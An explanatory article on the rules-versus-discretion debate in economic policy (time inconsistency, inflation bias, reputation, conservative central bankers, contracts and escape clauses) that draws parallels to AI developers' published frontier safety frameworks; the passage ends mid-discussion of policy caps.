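# Rules versus discretion in monetary and fiscal policy as a model for AI commitments

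## Background on rules, discretion and AI commitments

Rules versus discretion is a debate in economics over whether well-meaning monetary and fiscal policymakers should bind themselves in advance or judge each case as it comes. It began in the 1930s as an argument about money and later expanded to include government deficits and debt. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have faced a similar choice, because many of them have published promises about what they will or won't do if their systems become dangerous.

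A binding commitment can lead to better results than a free hand because people act on what they expect policymakers to do later. Plosser (2016), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, reports in *Commitment, Rules, and Discretion* that many policymakers are drawn to the opposite view, that flexibility can never do harm because a policymaker with a free hand can always choose what a bound one would have chosen. He argues that this view overlooks expectations, and he uses patents as an example. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly. Once a new drug exists, people would gain immediately if the government broke the promise and let anyone copy it. But companies that expect this will not pay for the research, and the drug will never be developed. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott formalized the general argument in 1977, which is why histories of the debate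 tend to divide at that year.

### The basic terms

In *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money*, Kovner (2026), research director of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, uses the everyday example of the screen-time limits people set on their own phones. Suppose someone decides in the morning to spend no more than thirty minutes on social media that evening. That is a rule, meaning a limit or formula for action set before the occasion it applies to. Someone who sets no limit and decides at nine o'clock whether to carry on has discretion, the freedom to choose whatever looks best at the time.

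A rule on its own may achieve little, since the person who set the limit can dismiss it with a tap. If a flatmate chooses the passcode and keeps it secret, the limit becomes a commitment, which is a promise about future action that is hard or impossible to break. Credibility is the degree to which other people expect the promise to hold and act on that expectation. A friend who believes in the limit will call in the evening instead of messaging through the app. An escape clause suspends the rule in stated circumstances, such as when a relative is in hospital.

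A rule can allow for changing circumstances. Dellas and Tavlas (2021), in *On the Evolution of the Rules versus Discretion Debate*, distinguish passive rules, which prescribe the same action in all circumstances, from activist rules, which specify in advance how the action will vary. "Thirty minutes on weekdays, an hour at weekends" is an activist rule, and it leaves no more room for discretion than a flat thirty minutes does. An escape clause is also part of the rule if anyone can check whether the stated circumstance has occurred, but it brings back a good deal of discretion if the person bound by the rule makes that judgment.

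Commitment also comes in degrees. Plosser thinks full commitment is impossible in a democracy because one legislature can repeal what another enacted. But repeal takes time and carries some political risk, which is often enough to make a legal promise more believable than a spoken one.

### What a central bank does

A central bank manages a country's money. US law directs the central bank there, the Federal Reserve (Fed), to pursue "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". To stimulate the economy, a central bank buys securities such as government bonds. The purchases raise bond prices, which lowers the interest rate that bonds pay, and leave commercial banks with more reserves to lend against. Borrowing gets cheaper and spending rises. To restrain the economy, the central bank does the reverse. Most central banks now set a short-term interest rate instead,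 but this affects spending in much the same way. Many countries also protect the central bank by law from politicians' instructions, on the theory, as Kovner puts it, that politicians facing re-election may favour a short burst of growth over long-term results.

Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise, and unemployment is the share of people wanting work who cannot find it. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study showing that British wages from 1861 to 1957 rose faster when unemployment was low. Economists came to treat this relationship, the "Phillips curve," as a trade-off in which a country could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation.

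Milton Friedman, the best-known advocate of monetary rules, argued in *The Role of Monetary Policy* (1968) that a central bank cannot keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting a higher but steady rate of inflation. Suppose it expands the money supply faster to bring unemployment down to 3 per cent, lower than the economy can sustain. Spending rises, and because people had set wages expecting stable prices, companies at first respond mostly by producing more and hiring. Selling prices then rise faster than wages. Each hour of work now costs employers less in real terms, although employees, still judging their pay by the old prices, believe they have had a rise. Once employees notice, they demand more, hiring falls back and unemployment returns to roughly where it began, with inflation now higher. To hold unemployment at 3 per cent, the central bank would have to surprise people again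 with still higher inflation. In Friedman's words, "A rising rate of inflation may reduce unemployment, a high rate will not." He called the level to which unemployment returns the "natural" rate, while stressing that laws and institutions such as minimum wages could shift it. He guessed, as a personal judgment, that the initial gain lasts two to five years, which is long enough to cover an election.

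### Deficits and debt

A government runs a deficit when it spends more in a year than it collects. Its debt is the total it still owes from past borrowing. Economists state both as shares of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, because the same sum is a heavier burden on a small economy than on a large one.

If a country has a GDP of 1,000 billion and its government collects 400 billion, spends 430 billion and already owes 600 billion, its deficit is 3 per cent of GDP and its debt is 60 per cent. A year later the debt is 630 billion. If GDP in money terms has grown by 5 per cent, to 1,050 billion, the debt is still 60 per cent of GDP, so a government can borrow every year without its debt ratio rising. If GDP has instead shrunk to 950 billion, the same borrowing raises the ratio to about 66 per cent.

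A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt or spending. Such limits cause trouble in recessions, when tax receipts fall, benefit payments rise and GDP shrinks. The ratios worsen without any change in policy, and a strict cap then forces cuts just when the economy is weakest. Governments have dealt with this by writing escape clauses, or by applying the limit to the structural balance, which is the budget balance after someone has estimated and removed the effect of the state of the economy.

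### The debate before 1977

Britain's Bank Charter Act of 1844, an early monetary limit, allowed the Bank of England to issue £14 million of notes without bullion behind them and required bullion, chiefly gold, for every note beyond that. In the crises of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government let the Bank set the limit aside. Historians often date the rules debate from the quarrel that led to the Act, but Dellas and Tavlas argue that both sides in that quarrel wanted an automatic mechanism and differed over how activist it should be. They date the debate from the University of Chicago in the 1930s, after a decade in which the Fed had pursued several incompatible aims at once and shifted between them.

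The founding text of the case for rules is *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy* (1936) by the Chicago economist Henry Simons, later reprinted in his *Economic Policy for a Free Society*. Simons accepted that a health authority needs room for judgment, but he thought money was different because, under an unpredictable monetary authority, anyone who starts or expands a company is mostly betting on what that authority will do next. He wanted the legislature to write a rule so well designed that people could afterwards hold to it on faith, "as a religion". He found it much harder to choose the rule. His favourite, a fixed quantity of money, was simple and needed almost no judgment to run. But people could hoard cash or spend it faster, and if the law fixed the quantity of money they might turn to substitutes such as savings deposits. Simons therefore settled for stabilising a price index,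 which he thought a poor system though "infinitely better than no system at all", and for the time being he accepted discretionary management.

Friedman was more definite, and wanted the central bank to announce a steady growth rate for the money supply and keep to it. He suggested 3 to 5 per cent a year for currency plus bank deposits, but he cared less about the exact figure than about its being public and constant. His main reason was that officials don't know enough to time their decisions well. He argued that monetary policy affects the economy only six to fifteen months after the decision, but officials respond to what they see today, so they act late and then overdo it. In 1966 the Fed tightened at least a year later than it should have, went too far, reversed at the end of the year and went too far again. Friedman also worried about political pressure and the lack of any standard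 for judging a central bank that had no rule.

Walter Heller, who had chaired President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, gave the mainstream reply. Hetzel (2007), in *Contributions of Milton Friedman to Economics*, quotes him from a debate with Friedman published in 1969: "let's not lock the steering gear into place". Later research partly supports both men. Dellas and Tavlas report that rules which respond to economic conditions do better than fixed ones like Friedman's, even when policymakers know little about how the economy works. This supports Heller's objection to fixed rules, but it does not justify leaving policy entirely to discretion.

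Robert Lucas made a different argument, now known as the Lucas critique, against the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) pointed out that these models estimate from past data how people respond to events, then hold those responses fixed when simulating a new policy. But people's responses depend on their expectations, which depend partly on policy. When policy changes, their responses change too, so the old estimates no longer apply.

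His Phillips-curve example shows how misleading the data can be. Suppliers see the price of their own product but cannot tell at once whether it has risen because demand for that product is up or because all prices are rising. They therefore produce more only when inflation surprises them:

output − normal output = *a* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

While average inflation is constant, so is expected inflation, and a statistician will find what looks like a dependable link between inflation and output, with slope *a*. If a government then permanently raises average inflation, expected inflation rises by the same amount and output does not change. The slope also shrinks as the general price level becomes more erratic, because suppliers read less into any one price. Lucas made a similar point about tax credits for investment. The standard estimate treated a credit as permanent,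 but companies would hurry to use a temporary one while it lasted. By his rough calculation, a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five would change investment about four and a half times as much as that estimate implied.

Advocates of rules took up Lucas's critique, but he wrote that he knew of no theoretical argument that rules must beat a capable authority. He made the narrower claim that economists can forecast a policy's effects only if the public understands the pattern it follows, so only rules can be compared scientifically. In 1976 the case for rules still lacked a reason why a competent and honest policymaker, free of political pressure, would do worse with discretion.

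### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve had published policies by December 2025, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

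Most of these policies are built around capability thresholds, which describe abilities an AI system might develop that would call for stronger protection. One threshold in the version of Anthropic's policy that METR reviewed was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer tests its models for such abilities, and if it finds one, it must take steps such as guarding the model against theft or blocking certain uses. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" level, and also during development for those that reach "Critical". These are activist rules in the sense used above, because the required action changes with a measurement. How much discretion remains depends on the kind of measurement. Magic and xAI rely on numerical test scores, whereas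 Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds, citing their flexibility.

Developers have also accepted or proposed limits on timing. A pause stops a model's development or release until some condition is met. METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting release and eight with conditions for halting development. A milder limit is a waiting period, in which the developer holds a finished model for a set time before putting it to a particular use.

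People working on AI already compare commitments to self-binding, using a metaphor also applied to central banks. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens without steering towards them, and Kovner uses the story to explain why governments make central banks independent. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, used the same metaphor in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay giving his own views. He wrote that people had taken the earlier policy for "binding ourselves to the mast" and that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, although the company had always been able to revise the document. A company that can rewrite its own policy is not bound as Odysseus was. It has made a rule, but whether it has also made a commitment depends on what it would lose by rewriting the policy.

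Karnofsky thinks a company that goes back on a commitment mainly faces embarrassment, and that this was meant to be enough, because a company that has publicly called a safeguard necessary will work hard to have it ready. He thinks stricter binding has both benefits and risks, since a promise that anticipates the future badly can oblige a company to do things that no longer help safety. He was arguing for a change he had pushed through himself, but economists with no such stake have made the same objection to rigid rules since Heller. Escape clauses have also been proposed for AI commitments. METR's original proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, would have let a developer continue past its own limits if rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The developer would have had to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities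 that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

### What the evidence can show

Evidence on whether binding decision-makers works comes from several kinds of source, each with its own weakness. Economists can use models to work out what follows if people foresee policy and policymakers cannot commit, but they have to assume that a real government is in that position. In laboratory experiments, researchers can give one group the power to commit and withhold it from another, which makes cause and effect fairly clear, though the players risk only small sums. Statistics across countries cover real economies, but the rules were not assigned at random, and a public that hates inflation may end up with both an independent central bank and stable prices without one having caused the other. Case histories can trace what happened in the months when a limit became hard to keep,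 which is lost in averages, but they don't show how typical the case was. For AI developers there is little evidence except case histories, and those go back only to September 2023.

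## Why well-meaning policymakers break good plans

Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the case for rules a reason it had lacked. They argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a policymaker who wants what the public wants and knows how the economy works can still get worse results than a simple rule would have given, because people anticipate what the policymaker will do.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott originally set out to show that governments could use optimal control, a mathematical method for steering a system over time, even when people form their expectations intelligently. They noticed that the method didn't give the best possible results, but at first they thought this was a minor problem. Criticism from the economist Christopher Sims did much to change their minds.

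### Planning against people who plan

A planner who uses optimal control picks, at each moment, the best action given the current situation, assuming that later decisions will follow the same principle. This works for a spacecraft, whose position depends only on where it was and which engines have fired. But companies and workers act today on what they expect policymakers to do later, which is why Kydland and Prescott describe economic planning as a game against rational people rather than against nature.

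Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would be best off if nobody built houses there. But once the houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost, and a government that cares about the residents will build them. People know this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers follow with the dams. If the government could convincingly rule out flood protection, it would never have to refuse anyone, because nobody would live there. Economists call this time inconsistency: the best plan made today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, though nobody's goals have changed. (The vocabulary is a trap. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice at each moment, so in their usage the consistent policy is the one that ends in dams.)

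The difference between the two policies comes down to one term in an equation. Suppose people make decisions in a first period and the government sets a policy in a second. The best plan for that policy satisfies

A + B × C = 0

where A is the net benefit of slightly more of the policy once the second period has arrived, B is how far people's earlier decisions shift because they expect it, and C is the value to society of such a shift. A government that waits until the second period looks only at A, since by then the earlier decisions are history. In the flood plain, B is the extra houses that people build because they expect levees, and C is negative. The best plan therefore stops short of levees that would look worth building on the day.

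Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the missing term concerns what people did before the decision. Kydland and Prescott stress that their policymaker takes the whole future into account. But it has no way to make its successors consider how their choices affect people today.

People already accept this for patents, so they debate how long a patent should last, which means comparing rules. In other fields, people were still making the mistake in 1977. Some wanted to tax away the "excessive" profits of oil companies and argued, correctly, that the tax could not affect past drilling, but companies that expect such taxes will drill less in future.

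Kydland and Prescott also simulated what happens when a government ignores the problem. In their model economy, statisticians estimate how companies' investment responds to conditions, and the government uses optimal control to set a tax credit that should steady the economy. Companies adjust to the new policy, which changes the relationship the statisticians estimated, so they estimate it again, the government recalculates the credit, and the cycle repeats. In one run, the economy improved for two rounds and then deteriorated, settling at a result clearly worse than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the economy never settled, and its swings grew with every round. Kydland and Prescott chose parameter values they considered plausible, so the runs show that well-informed fine-tuning can destabilise an economy, but not how often it does.

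As a remedy, Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules simple, so that everyone can see when a government departs from one, and delaying when new rules take effect. Congress might, for example, pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only two years later. Legislators could then hardly exploit people's existing expectations, because people would have two years to revise them.

### The inflation bias, step by step

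The best-known application is to inflation. Kydland and Prescott sketched it, and *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) added an account of how people form their expectations. Both papers use unemployment, but the logic is easier to follow with output.

Let *p* be inflation, *e* the inflation people expected when they agreed wages, and *y* the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. As in Lucas's supply equation, only surprises move output:

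y = p − e

The policymaker dislikes inflation and also dislikes missing a target *k* for output:

loss = p² + L(y − k)²

*L* is the weight on output. In this example, *L* = 1 and *k* = 2, so the policymaker cares equally about both aims and wants output to be 2 per cent above normal.

Suppose the policymaker promises zero inflation, people believe the promise, and the policymaker keeps it. Output stays at its normal level, 2 per cent below the target, and the loss is 4. But if people expect zero inflation and the policymaker creates 1 per cent instead, output rises by 1 per cent and the loss falls to 1 + 1 = 2. Inflation of 2 per cent would bring output up to the target but raise the loss back to 4, so 1 per cent minimises the loss.

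People who understand this will not expect zero. If they expect 1 per cent, the policymaker's best choice is 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, it is 1.75. In general, the best choice is halfway between the expected rate and 2.

Expected and actual inflation therefore push each other up until both reach 2 per cent, where the policymaker has no reason to depart from what people expect. Output is back at its normal level, and the loss is 4 + 4 = 8.

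| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of zero, kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Successful surprise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Discretion that everyone foresees | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Zero inflation that nobody expected | 2 | 0 | −2 | 16 |

The extra 2 points of inflation are the inflation bias, which in general equals L × k. They do not raise output, which is the same as under the kept promise. The policymaker cannot solve this simply by choosing zero inflation. If wages already allow for 2 per cent inflation, choosing zero pushes output below normal and doubles the loss, as the last row shows.

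Barro and Gordon wrote that when a central bank can't commit to future policy, telling it to deliver stable prices is like advising companies to produce more from the same inputs. The bank is already making its best choice under the circumstances, so useful advice from economists has to concern the institutions that create those circumstances.

### What the result needs

Three conditions produce the bias. People must act on their expectations before the policymaker moves, the policymaker must want more than is attainable, and it must be free to depart from its plan. If people could set wages after seeing inflation, no surprise would be possible, and the policymaker would choose zero inflation. If *k* were 0, the policymaker would have no reason to attempt a surprise. If it could bind itself, the loss would be 4 instead of 8.

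The condition on *k* looks odd for a policymaker who shares the public's goals. Barro and Gordon justify it by pointing to income taxes and unemployment benefits, which lead people to work less than would be best collectively. Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, explains why people still try not to be misled about prices. Each person gains when others misjudge prices and work more, because tax revenue rises, but nobody gains from misjudging prices themselves. A government that serves the public therefore still has a reason to mislead it about prices.

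The same problem arises wherever a government can take advantage of decisions that people can no longer reverse. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) calculated that, with about $1 trillion of US debt outstanding in 1981, one percentage point of surprise inflation was worth some $10 billion to the government. Lenders charge higher interest if they foresee this.

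### Other reasons for breaking a promise

Policymakers also break promises for reasons that have little to do with time inconsistency, and the remedies differ.

A short-sighted policymaker gives too little weight to later harm. Better foresight would fix that, but Kydland and Prescott's policymaker has perfect foresight and still goes wrong. A change of government brings in people with different goals, who may never have wanted the old promise. A rule that is hard to repeal protects against both short-sightedness and changes of government, but after a change of government it also stops voters from getting the policy they chose.

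New information is a better excuse for breaking a plan. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, give the example of a river that rarely floods but sweeps away the homes of people who had ignored no warning. Refusing them help would do little to discourage reckless building. A well-written promise would have allowed for such a case, and Barro and Gordon work out the ideal promise of this kind for inflation. The central bank inflates more than people expected in emergencies such as wars, and less than they expected in quiet times, so that expected inflation averages zero. Unexpectedly low inflation depresses output, but a bank that avoids it in quiet times and still inflates more in emergencies has gone back to discretion.

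Pressure from rivals can make a promise harder to keep. Suppose a government promises not to subsidise its steelmakers, and a neighbouring country then subsidises its own. The government may abandon the promise, even though its own public's expectations did not tempt it to. A more binding commitment would make the government keep its promise but could leave its steelmakers worse off, so the more natural remedy is an agreement that covers both countries.

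Real cases often mix these motives, and a policymaker who breaks a promise will usually prefer to cite new information. A useful test is whether the policymaker would still have wanted to be held to the promise if they had known, when they made it, everything that would happen. They would if the problem is time inconsistency, but may not if they failed to foresee something important.

### Reputation in place of a binding rule

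A policymaker who will face the same public next year risks losing its trust by creating surprise inflation. In Barro and Gordon's model of reputation, people expect the promised inflation rate as long as the policymaker did what they expected last time. After a surprise, they expect the discretionary rate for one period and then go back to expecting the promised rate.

With the numbers above, a surprise reduces this year's loss from 4 to 2 and raises next year's from 4 to 8. Let *d* be the weight the policymaker gives today to one unit of loss next year, so a *d* of 0.95 means discounting the future by about 5 per cent a year. The policymaker keeps the promise if the weighted extra loss next year, 4d, is at least the 2 saved this year, which requires d ≥ 1/2. If the public never forgives, the extra loss of 4 recurs every year, the weighted total is 4d/(1 − d), and the policymaker keeps the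 promise if d ≥ 1/3.

Almost anyone who expects to stay in office would meet either condition. But *d* also depends on the chance of staying in office. A policymaker who has a 60 per cent chance of losing office within the year, and doesn't care what happens after that, has a *d* of about 0.38. That is too low if the public forgives after a year, but high enough if it never forgives.

Below the threshold, reputation can still support a less ambitious promise. If *d* is 1/4 and the public forgives after a year, a promise of zero inflation fails, but a promise of two-thirds of a per cent holds, because the policymaker gains less from a surprise when the promised rate is higher. Barro and Gordon found a similar compromise in their own example, which uses a slightly different loss formula. Under that formula, one period of punishment can never sustain zero inflation if the policymaker discounts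 the future at all. The exact threshold therefore reflects the choice of formula more than the behaviour of any real central bank.

Concern for reputation is also least likely to restrain a policymaker in a crisis, when restraint is most needed. Suppose a recession raises the output target to 4 for a single year. Surprise inflation that year reduces the policymaker's loss by 8, while a year of lost trust afterwards still adds only 4, so no amount of patience will keep the policymaker to zero inflation. Even if the public's trust is lost permanently, *d* has to be at least 2/3. People who see the recession coming will stop expecting zero inflation before the policymaker has done anything.

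A known end date causes a different problem. In the final year, nothing deters the government from surprise inflation, so people expect the discretionary inflation rate whatever it has done before. Keeping inflation low the year before therefore gains the government nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Backus and Driffill (1985), in *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime*, avoided this result by assuming that the public does not know what kind of government it faces. People learn from what the government does, so even one that intends to inflate eventually may gain by appearing strict for a while.

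Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, modelled two types of policymaker. One has bound itself to zero inflation, and the other has not but can imitate it. If the discount rate is 20 per cent and inflation stays at zero, the public's estimate of the chance that the policymaker is committed rises from 22 to 36 to 60 per cent over the last three years. Over the same years, the chance that an uncommitted policymaker keeps imitating falls from 49 to 38 per cent and then to zero. Throughout, people expect inflation to be 40 per cent of the discretionary rate.

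This doubt hurts the policymaker who is genuinely committed to zero inflation. People expect some inflation, so when the policymaker delivers none, output stays below normal year after year. Backus and Driffill reached a related conclusion in *Inflation and Reputation* (1984), that an attempt to bring inflation down may cause a recession even if prices are perfectly flexible.

Rogoff thought it premature to rely on these models. Most of them have many possible outcomes, some with low inflation and some with high, with no explanation of how millions of people who never consult each other would settle on a good one. When a model has only one outcome, small changes in what people know can change it. For example, the outcome can depend on whether the strict policymaker is a robot programmed never to inflate or a person who dislikes inflation more than most.

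Reputation also depends on people being able to see what the policymaker did. In *["Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years]*, 

Stokey (2003) compares a central bank's promise to fix the exchange rate with a promise to fix the growth rate of money. Anyone can check the exchange rate daily. Money growth is harder to observe, so people judge it by inflation. But inflation also moves for reasons outside the bank's control, so a run of bad luck can destroy trust in a bank that kept its promise. A bank that cannot commit may therefore do better by fixing the exchange rate, even if this makes inflation somewhat more variable.

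### Do central banks behave this way?

Some economists who know central banks well doubt that the temptation works as the model assumes. Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* that a central bank without any means of commitment need not produce an inflation bias. Average inflation does not depend on how strongly the bank responds to recessions, so the bank can respond to them and still keep the average low. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Fed, argued similarly in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that central bankers who understand that surprise inflation brings no lasting gain can simply choose not to create it.

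In the model, this could mean that officials aim for normal output, so *k* is 0. The bias then disappears, as Barro and Gordon had already pointed out in a footnote, where they noted that society may do better if its policymaker does not share its preferences. It could also mean that officials still want more output but hold back. That works only if the public believes they will, and a bank that inherits expectations of 2 per cent inflation faces a loss of 16 in the year it first holds back. The objection therefore explains how a trusted central bank keeps inflation low more convincingly than it explains how a distrusted one brings it down.

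Ireland (1998), in *Does the Time-Consistency Problem Explain the Behavior of Inflation*, tested Barro and Gordon's version of the model on quarterly US data from 1960 to 1997. In that version, policymakers are more tempted to inflate when the natural rate of unemployment is higher, so inflation and unemployment should rise and fall together over long periods. Both rose until the early 1980s and fell afterwards, and Ireland's tests rejected the hypothesis that the two had no lasting link.

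The model did much worse from quarter to quarter. Ireland tested ten restrictions it places on short-run movements and obtained a test statistic of 275, when the threshold for rejecting them at the 0.1 per cent level was 29.6. The main failure was that departures from the long-run link between inflation and unemployment lasted a long time, whereas in the model they should be random. Ireland thought it unreasonable to expect more from three simple equations. The model's long-run success is also weak evidence, because it rests largely on one rise and one fall, and other explanations of that period's inflation predict the same pattern. If the model is right, the low inflation of the 1990s owed much to good luck with unemployment, and Ireland warned that high inflation would return with bad luck unless the Fed could commit more credibly.

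Stokey considers the main theoretical questions about time inconsistency settled, but she thinks many of the biggest policy blunders came from incompetence or pressure from interest groups. This weakens Kydland and Prescott's argument as an account of history, but the case for rules remains. In one of her models, power passes at random between a far-sighted government and a short-sighted one. The far-sighted government has to distort its own policy because people fear what the short-sighted one might do. If short-sighted governments are likely enough, a simple rule helps because it restrains them a great deal and does little harm under a far-sighted one.

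## How tightly to bind a policymaker, in theory

An activist rule, which varies with conditions, can respond to any event that its drafters foresaw and that outsiders can check. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) reports that reviews in the 1980s already treated the debate as settled in favour of rules, as long as the policymaker knows nothing that the public doesn't. Rules are harder to design for events that nobody foresaw and for conditions that only the policymaker can see. In those cases, a strict rule prevents sensible responses as well as abuse, while a loose one lets the policymaker avoid it by repeatedly claiming emergencies.

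Adding shocks to the earlier inflation example illustrates this numerically. The policymaker wants output 2 per cent above normal, and discretion produces 2 per cent inflation with no gain in output. In the extended example, a shock raises or lowers output by 2 per cent with equal probability after people have agreed wages, and only the central bank sees it in time to act. A strict rule of zero inflation gives an average loss of 8. Discretion gives 10, because the bank cushions the shocks but the inflation bias remains. If the shocks are 3 per cent instead, discretion is better, with an average loss of 12.5 compared with 13 under the rule.

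The ideal promise would be 1 per cent inflation after a bad shock and a 1 per cent fall in prices after a good one, for an average loss of 6. But if people believed it, the bank would gain in either case by creating one percentage point more inflation than it had promised. In practice shocks vary in size, so people who see only the inflation rate could not tell whether the bank had broken its promise or responded to a worse shock. Economists have proposed several ways of bringing the average loss closer to 6.

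### A conservative central banker

Rogoff (1985) showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that a society can do better by appointing a "conservative" central banker, one who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than the public does. Such a banker has less to gain from surprise inflation, so people expect lower inflation and settle for smaller wage rises.

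In the example, a banker who puts about 0.3 times as much weight on output as the public does lowers average inflation from 2 to 0.6 per cent and the average loss to 6.9. In bad years, however, this banker lets output fall about 1.5 per cent below normal, whereas one who shared the public's preferences would limit the fall to 1 per cent.

Rogoff found that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. A banker who cares slightly about output makes every recession milder by allowing a little inflation, which does almost no harm when inflation is close to zero. A banker who ignores output completely is therefore never the best choice, unless there are no shocks to respond to.

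Appointing a conservative central banker works worst in a deep recession, when the banker does too little and the government will most regret the choice. The government also has to guess a candidate's preferences from speeches and past votes, which an ambitious candidate can tailor to get the job.

### A contract for the central bank

Carl Walsh proposed changing the banker's incentives instead of choosing an unusual banker. In *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995), he showed that a contract could remove the inflation bias without weakening the response to shocks. Under this contract, the government fines the banker, or cuts the bank's budget, by a fixed amount for every percentage point of inflation.

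In the example, when people expect zero inflation, the first small surprise reduces the loss at a rate of 4 units per point of inflation. A fine of 4 units per point cancels the temptation to create one. Because the fine per point is the same in good years and bad, it lowers inflation equally in both without changing the difference between them. The bank then chooses the ideal policy, which is 1 per cent inflation after a bad shock and minus 1 per cent after a good one.

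| Arrangement | Average inflation (%) | Average loss to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2 | 10 |
| Zero inflation in every year | 0 | 8 |
| Conservative banker | 0.6 | 6.9 |
| Contract | 0 | 6 |

This solution assumes that the banker weighs money against the public good at a known rate. A banker who cares only about the public good will ignore the fine, and one who is rich or about to retire may not care much about it either. Athey and colleagues say that governments rarely, if ever, use such contracts, and that the main task for economists who study them is to explain why.

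A numerical target can also remove the bias, without any payment. Lars Svensson showed this in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, where the government sets the target below the inflation rate it wants, by the amount of the bias. In the example, it would set a target of minus 2 per cent and get zero inflation on average. This gives the same result as Walsh's contract and a better one than Rogoff's banker, provided that a slump in one year does not carry over into the next. But the bank would overshoot its official target year after year, and the government would have to persuade people that the target still meant something.

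Rogoff's conservative central banker is still useful when the inflation bias varies. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, consider workers who learn something about the coming shock before they agree on wages. The temptation to create surprise inflation then differs from year to year. A fixed fine or target that is right on average will be wrong in most years, but a conservative banker is less tempted in every year.

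### Overrides and escape clauses

Another approach is to keep a strict rule for ordinary times but allow departures at a penalty. Robert Flood and Peter Isard proposed this in *Monetary Policy Strategies* (1989). Their central bank follows a simple rule and incurs a fixed penalty, such as public embarrassment or a formal inquiry, if it breaks it. The bank therefore breaks the rule when a shock is large enough to justify the penalty, but not for small temptations.

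Susanne Lohmann combined this idea with Rogoff's in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, the government appoints a conservative central banker but can override him if it accepts a penalty. After a small shock, an override isn't worth the penalty, so the banker does as he likes. After a large shock, he knows the government would step in, so he gives way just far enough to prevent it. The government never has to use its power, yet policy becomes more flexible when flexibility matters most. The best penalty is above zero, since an override without one would bring back discretion, but low enough that the government would be willing to override the banker in a crisis.

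A weakness of escape clauses is that they depend on what people expect. Suppose that a government promises zero inflation but can suspend the promise if it accepts a penalty of 5 units of loss, and that a shock lowers output by 2 per cent in one year out of ten. If people expect suspensions only in the bad years, they expect average inflation of about 0.2 per cent. Suspending the promise would then reduce the government's other losses by 2.4 units in an ordinary year, which is less than the penalty, and by 8.9 units in a bad year, so the government suspends it only in bad years, as intended.

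But if people expect a suspension every year, they expect 2.2 per cent inflation and set wages to match. Keeping the promise would then cause a recession, so suspending it saves 8.8 even in an ordinary year, and the government suspends it as people expected. The same clause at the same cost can therefore produce either outcome, depending on what people expect.

### McCallum's objection

All these arrangements need someone to uphold them. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, Bennett McCallum argued in 1995 that contracts between a government and its central bank do not overcome the temptation to break promises but "merely relocate it." Once people have agreed wages expecting the banker to be fined for any inflation, the government would itself gain from surprise inflation. It can waive the fine, dismiss the conservative banker or pass a law that makes overrides free. A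 government that could be trusted not to do so could have been trusted with monetary policy in the first place.

Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) replied that changing an institution is harder than changing a policy. Political institutions can slow or prevent the renegotiation of a contract, or reduce what the government gains by renegotiating. They gave the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. A treaty sets out its powers, and amending the treaty takes the agreement of every member state.

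Slow repeal protects a central bank law in the same way as Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay for new rules, because people can revise their wages before the change takes effect. Clayton and Schaab (2023) build on the same logic in *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, where a central bank may change its own target as economic conditions shift, but only with one period's notice. In their model, this bank does as well as if it could commit fully and the public knew everything the bank knew.

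McCallum's point still holds for a government with enough votes and enough time, which can undo any delegation.

### Why the best rule is often a cap

A legislature can also leave the policymaker free up to a limit. Suppose the right level of some policy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the policymaker can see the right level, and the policymaker always wants 0.2 more than that. The public's loss is the square of the gap between the level the policymaker chooses and the right level.

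With full freedom, the actor overshoots by 0.2 every time, for a loss of 0.2² = 0.040. If the law fixes the policy at 0.5, the actor can't overshoot, but the policy no longer varies with the need, and the average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. Asking the actor to report the need doesn't help, because an actor who knows its report will set the policy will add 0.2 to the true need.

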